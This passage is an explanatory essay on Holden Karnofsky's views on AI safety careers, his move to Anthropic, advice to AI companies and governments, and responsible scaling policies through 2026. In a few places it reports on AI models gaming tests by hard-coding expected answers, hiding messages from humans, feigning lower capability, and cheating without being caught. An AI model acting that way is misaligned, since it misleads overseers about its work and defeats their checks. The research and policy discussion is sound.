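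Karnofsky looked mainly for organisations that focused strongly on AI and had at least ten openings on 80,000 Hours' job board. He added METR, a smaller organisation, because he advised it and knew it well. He repeated his disclosure about Anthropic and OpenAI, and listed the three companies by number of employees.

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that in 2021 he could suggest little to people who wanted to help. They could theorise about alignment or try to convince others to worry, and they rarely knew whether they had achieved anything. By 2025 he could list 39 projects. Researchers could find out whether AI systems can send each other messages that humans can't detect, or pretend to be less capable than they are. They could train AI to do alignment research, or design ways to monitor how people use AI while protecting their privacy. Other projects included stockpiling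 better masks for a pandemic, tracking how many people fall in love with AI companions, and giving models a way to end conversations in case their welfare matters.

Karnofsky thought most people would find this kind of work healthier, because they would have a manager, a defined problem and a way to tell whether they had solved it. He gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model only appears to have done a task, perhaps by writing the expected answers into a program. It apparently helps somewhat to tell the model during training that such tricks are acceptable, and to tell it the opposite when people use it for real work. The training then doesn't reward it for disobeying instructions.

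Researchers can count how often a model cheats before and after such a change, but Karnofsky acknowledged that the change might just teach the model to cheat without getting caught. He thought the models of 2025 were too unreliable and limited to hide their cheating completely. That is less reassuring now that models often recognise tests. His claim that people will know whether their work succeeded therefore applies better to stockpiling masks than to alignment.

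Karnofsky advised readers to find several jobs that might plausibly be the best and take the one where they expected to thrive, because estimates of impact soon become too uncertain to tell the jobs apart. He suggested looking first at organisations with many openings, and perhaps leaning a little towards nonprofits because this order favours companies. He called it "insane" to be concerned about AI and never to have looked for a job in the field.

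The AI safety field has grown but is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The new figure is probably too low, because commenters pointed to dozens of missing organisations, including Chinese ones, and the author agreed to add some. Even so, one commenter noted that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

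### Karnofsky's own choice

After leaving Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center, he wrote about voluntary safety commitments. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which didn't announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in Fortune the next month, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. They pointed out that Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei (the president) and her brother Dario Amodei (the chief executive and Karnofsky's former roommate) now all held influential roles there.

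Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a leading company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract talent by being responsible so that rivals have to follow, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave. He had once doubted that any company could compete with the leading AI companies and still prioritize safety, but he thought Anthropic was managing it so far. He also had a personal reason to join Anthropic, which is fair but applies to few of his readers. Nonprofits can offer neutrality, but because of his marriage, nobody would consider him neutral wherever he worked.

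Many critics think that joining a leading AI company is wrong in itself. They regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone, so anyone who joins makes it worse. Karnofsky accepted the moral reasoning but thought it didn't fit the AI race, because too many competitors don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He guessed that if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown but thought the overall result would be bad.

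Wiblin suggested that the critics' argument might have held in about 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that a mass withdrawal would have had a larger, though still moderate, effect then, but doubted that people would have used the extra time well. His disagreement with Grace therefore depends largely on how much the field would slow without worried employees, and how much good the delay would do. Karnofsky said he was reasonably well placed to know what the main players tell people in private, but he offered only his own judgement.

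Wiblin also raised the objection that Anthropic might abandon its promises, since many people felt that OpenAI had duped them. Karnofsky advised against trusting any AI company because of a single promise or governance arrangement. He said people could compare a company's whole record with its competitors', or do useful safety work without trusting any company. Wiblin also estimated that Karnofsky's family had tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Karnofsky called concern about this "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, but didn't expect people to believe him and asked them to judge his arguments instead. Outsiders will find that difficult, because his central argument relies on private knowledge of his competitors.

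Karnofsky thought most safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they could find, because careless companies would otherwise gain a hiring advantage. Another objection is that they might do more good at the most reckless company they could stand, where a few of them could push for cheap precautions. He thought perhaps one or two in ten should try this. He added that when safety staff leave, companies often move other employees into their jobs, so someone who joins a careless company's safety team may add less than they expect.

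### Work that backfires

Karnofsky doesn't claim to know that his own work is helping. He told 80,000 Hours that even alignment research could do harm, because a promising technique could draw people away from a better one, persuade them that the problem is solved, or help a would-be dictator control an army of AIs. Even annoying the wrong person could do damage. Wiblin suggested that over the next few decades, some projects might be 60% likely to help, if they had any effect. Karnofsky found that more reasonable for small goals, but he put the odds that any one person's work would help the whole long-term future at slightly worse than 51 to 49.

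He thought the field as a whole could still have better odds than a coin toss, because many people's mistakes can partly cancel out. If 1,100 people each have an independent 51% chance of helping, and their contributions are all the same size, the chance that more than half of them help is about 74%. With 10,000 people, it is about 98%. But this depends heavily on independence. If most of them have joined the same few companies because of the same argument, and the argument is wrong, hiring more of them will add to the harm.

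## What AI companies and governments should do

How much good people do by joining an AI company depends largely on how the company behaves. Karnofsky wrote *What AI companies can do today to help* for firms that were advancing the state of the art, or that might one day control how people use very powerful AI. He said on Cold Takes that for every item on his list he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort, beyond what it would do for profit alone, but he chose not to name them. Companies might make some of these efforts to attract staff or good press, but he found that encouraging too, since it meant enough people cared about AI risk for companies to benefit from being cautious. TYPE III AUDIO lists the post among the readings for the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course.

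### Research, security and standards

Karnofsky's basic advice follows from his four measures. Companies should hire for their safety teams, give those teams real power, encourage their best flexible researchers to join them and find ways to work with outside safety researchers. Because extreme security could take years to build, he wanted companies to hire people both to handle everyday threats and to experiment with exotic defences.

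Karnofsky offered a one-sentence template for standards, with two blanks for a company to fill in: what an AI system would have to be able to do to count as dangerous, and what safety and security measures the company would take if it saw that ability. For instance, a company might decide that a model is dangerous if it can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and that nobody may release such a model until outsiders have tried and failed to get that help from it. Writing this down early makes it harder for the company to decide later, when it has a product ready to release, that the ability isn't so worrying.

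### Less hype

Karnofsky wanted companies to avoid unnecessarily publicizing AI or speeding up its development, because he thought the world needed time. Alignment research, security and standards were all at a very early stage, and public understanding of the risks might improve with time. Too much money arriving too fast could also create many reckless competitors.

Some people told Karnofsky it was too late to worry about hype. He replied that the public soon moves on to another story, that there were still many things AI couldn't do, and that investment had plenty of room to grow. Others thought hype was useful because it showed society what was coming. He repeated his worry that people would grasp AI's power but miss the danger. He also doubted that society could adapt to problems as they appeared, because he expected explosively fast change once AI was powerful enough.

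In a footnote, Karnofsky mentioned two better arguments for developing AI quickly. Someone might like the current balance of power between countries and fear that it will get worse. Or they might worry that AI's arrival would be more abrupt if it came later. If someone invented extremely powerful AI tomorrow, the world's computers could run only a limited number of copies, but in 50 years they might run vastly more. He answered that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that the need for more time was especially pressing if it came that soon. This explains why he valued delay, but it doesn't refute either argument, and he called his view only a best guess.

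### Preparing to give up profit

An ordinary company may find it hard to do the right thing even if its managers want to. Karnofsky pointed out that shareholders could sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable AI system, even one that threatened a global catastrophe. Becoming a public benefit corporation can reduce this problem by giving a company's leaders more legal freedom to consider society's interests. But shareholders normally choose the board, which can replace the chief executive, so he also suggested arrangements such as having a nonprofit control the business, citing OpenAI as an example.

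Karnofsky thought companies should already be discussing what they would do in an emergency, including when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell if they believed they had built a dangerous one, and when they would go to the government. They should also discuss whether they would use AI that could do most human work for safety research or to build even stronger AI. They could practise on smaller decisions, such as whether to publish a breakthrough or which outside researchers should have access to a model, perhaps with the help of an advisory board.

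Karnofsky also advised companies to choose employees and investors who would probably accept a decision to give up a fortune, and to warn employees about such decisions in advance. He wrote that he wouldn't want to run a company that had just made one while angry employees asked what their shares were worth. A company listed on the stock market can't choose its investors this way, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

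He also recommended that companies make public or internal commitments about how they would handle difficult situations, including when it would be too dangerous to continue. He thought these should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. Even a non-binding commitment might make a company more likely to do the right thing when that conflicted with profit.

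A careful company also has to succeed commercially, and Karnofsky compared balancing caution and success to walking a tightrope. He wrote little about how to succeed because he had no special insight into it and expected companies to focus on it anyway.

### Measures he doubted

When a company says a decision is for the good of humanity, Karnofsky asks whether a purely commercial company might have made the same one. For example, training a model not to use toxic language makes the product easier to sell but may do nothing about the risks he fears most.

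He supported some restrictions on using AI for pornography or misleading images, depending on the details, but didn't consider them a key way to reduce the risks that concerned him most. He was also sceptical of open-sourcing models, which means publishing them for anyone to use and modify. He thought this could add to the hype and make standards harder to enforce, and he didn't want everyone to have immediate access to something that might become more powerful than nuclear weapons. In the LessWrong copy of his Cold Takes post, he called open-sourcing mostly negative, or at best neutral, for the risks that concerned him most, while on his blog he wrote only that he didn't tend to think it highly beneficial.

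Karnofsky didn't think AI companies should try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought building relationships with policymakers could be good.

### Should the companies simply stop?

On the EA Forum, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Karnofsky had left out the most obvious advice, that AI companies should shut down their AI research, perhaps for a few centuries. He doubted that regulation or gentle persuasion would achieve this, and wanted to make AI research morally taboo, so that people would refuse to do it, invest in it or vote for politicians who supported it. If companies were risking human extinction without credible safeguards, he wrote, people should call them evil until they stopped. When another commenter objected that market forces were too strong, Miller replied that moral disgust can be stronger than greed, and that taboos had held back many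 other fields of research.

Karnofsky said that a way to slow or stop AI reliably and worldwide would be worth considering, but he didn't think advising particular companies to close was a promising step towards it. Slowing only the more cautious companies could be worse than slowing none.

This is a good reply to the idea of asking one company to stop, but Miller wanted to stigmatise the whole industry. Even so, the stigma would probably affect people who already worry about AI risk more than people who find the worry ridiculous, so the reckless companies might keep their staff while the careful ones lost theirs.

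### Why he was wary of governments

Four days after his post on AI companies, Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he was "honestly nervous" about most ways governments could get involved in AI. He was thinking mainly of the United States. He argued that people still knew very little about the situations governments would face, and that governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He therefore preferred that they keep their options open rather than commit to specific regulations or projects yet. He also thought they were far too attached to the competition frame and not receptive enough to the caution frame.

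Companies also compete, but Karnofsky explained in a footnote why he was more willing to advise them than governments. They are already dedicated to AI, and one person inside a company can have a large influence on its decisions. Lobbying a government makes AI a bigger political issue, and it is much harder to predict what the government will then do about it.

Karnofsky first advised against premature action, including more research into making AI more capable. He also wanted governments to build expertise by hiring and training people who could take the worst risks seriously and weigh caution against competition. He said voters could help by keeping "terrible people" out of power.

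Apart from this general preparation, his top recommendation was to gather intelligence on AI in other countries. A government needs to know if another country is about to deploy something dangerous. If no country is, knowing that could prevent a paranoid race. But officials who think mainly about competition may treat any foreign progress as a reason to speed up, so the recommendation is safer in a government that has already followed his advice about expertise.

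He listed several other steps with few downsides:

- Fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spend over $10 billion a year.
- Preserve the ability to monitor and regulate AI later.
- Get to know leading AI researchers and organisations before a crisis.
- Help AI companies with information security, and perhaps even enforce it, because governments are often better at stopping determined spies.

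Enforcing security would be the kind of specific regulation Karnofsky otherwise wanted to postpone. It is a reasonable exception because companies will need to protect powerful models in almost any future.

Sam Ward, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the companies post, was surprised that anyone would discourage government attention. He argued that governments have at least some incentive to consider the public good, whereas corporations have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others. He cited the East India Company, which he said had been indifferent while millions died in Bengal, and today's tobacco and fossil fuel firms. He thought a few AI companies might govern themselves better, but he didn't expect that to be reliable or widespread. Karnofsky saw some truth in this but thought premature government involvement had big downsides too. Karnofsky's warning about shareholder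 lawsuits supports Ward's view of corporations, so they differed mainly over timing.

### Responsible scaling policies

Karnofsky's sentence with two blanks soon became the responsible scaling policy, which he worked with METR to develop and promote during 2023. Anthropic's first such policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

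When people asked whether he would prefer a pause in AI development, Karnofsky answered in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that there would be one immediately if everyone shared his views. Governments around the world would halt general improvements in AI capabilities, production of the most useful AI chips, and research into better algorithms. The pause would last until people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another might follow. He thought this could plausibly take decades. If developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90%.

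He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because the campaign might produce only a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without a ban. If a ban covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, developers could catch up very quickly when it ended. Rules with loopholes might also drive the worried people out of the field while the rest raced ahead. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than current ones, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought an executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

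Karnofsky liked scaling policies as a compromise. People who think the danger is far away and people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead can both agree that developers should stop if a particular warning sign appears. He hoped this would build support for well-designed regulation. He now called such regulation necessary and thought it should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules, though eight months earlier he had wanted governments to avoid committing to specific regulations.

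Leahy and Gabe, who wanted to stop all progress towards human-level AI, attacked such policies on the EA Forum. They complained that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop, but endorsed scaling policies much more loudly. They called this lying, and said it let companies dismiss a halt as extreme. A commenter replied that it isn't dishonest to want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Karnofsky's post is a good example of doing this openly, since it states both his ideal and his compromise. But the critics' political concern still holds, because a company can quote the compromise and ignore the ideal.

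### How binding is Anthropic's policy?

By July 2025 Karnofsky was describing company safety in more modest terms. He told 80,000 Hours about Open Philanthropy's farm animal campaigns, in which activists asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough to get a pledge. He guessed that companies had kept about half of the pledges, maybe more, and thought the campaigns were probably Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. They worked because the changes were cheap. He wanted people to find similarly cheap ways for AI companies to reduce risk without losing the race, and said the goal was to make the situation better, even if that didn't make it good. A similar rate of kept promises would be much less reassuring if the promises were meant to prevent a catastrophe.

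Anthropic's own written promise was still strong in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led the new version's development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

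Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI also noted that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit reaching a higher danger level, because reaching one would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

Karnofsky explained his reasons when the new version came out. He thought the old policy had worked well in pushing many departments to cooperate on making it harder to trick the models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. But the next level would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He also thought Anthropic might spend a long time unable to show that the risk was low or to convince anyone that it was high. If it paused alone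 during that time, people might think it was raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause without regulation had never been one of his main goals for these policies. That fits with *We're Not Ready*, where he hoped that agreement on conditional pauses would lead to laws. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was promising to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

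Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it makes some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same. It calls the goals in its published safety roadmap "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress openly.

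Anthropic has reached a threshold that shows the difference. The threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. It didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met it.

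At this point, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Its own plan is less demanding and includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic also promised to develop an internal method that would outperform its public bounty programme at finding ways past its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so in October, almost three months early.

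So the policy is now much closer to Karnofsky's original advice that commitments should be non-binding. He argued that such commitments would help when safety conflicted with profit, but that is when a company will be most tempted to revise them. A flexible policy still allows restraint. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

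### From keeping options open to regulation

Karnofsky doesn't believe voluntary measures can be enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get risk truly low without government policy playing an important role, because everyone would have to follow the same rules. He still thought companies were far easier to influence than governments, since in politics every interested party fights over every line of a law.

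In 2023, the guide to Karnofsky's AI writing on Cold Takes called his suggestions to governments "preliminary" and said he hoped to publish an updated piece in the coming months. He doesn't seem to have done so. *We're Not Ready* covers some of the same topics, and he later wrote a report on "if-then commitments", the idea behind scaling policies, but neither is the broader list of policy ideas he had described.

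California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reported that California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

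Most of these rules require companies to disclose what they are doing, but don't forbid them to build anything. They fit Karnofsky's 2023 advice fairly well, because they help governments learn about AI and let governments choose stronger measures later. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that policies which only preserve options or provide information "are not enough".

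In November, Amodei (2026) proposed stronger federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress may become more willing to regulate AI when the Democrats take control in January, though the White House might resist.

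Unlike disclosure laws, the waiting period would slow all the American companies at once, so it wouldn't put the cautious ones at a disadvantage. It would also test Karnofsky's earlier worry about rules that are hard to undo, because Congress would have to define a "much stronger" model, and a definition that makes sense in 2027 could be out of date long before Congress manages to amend it.
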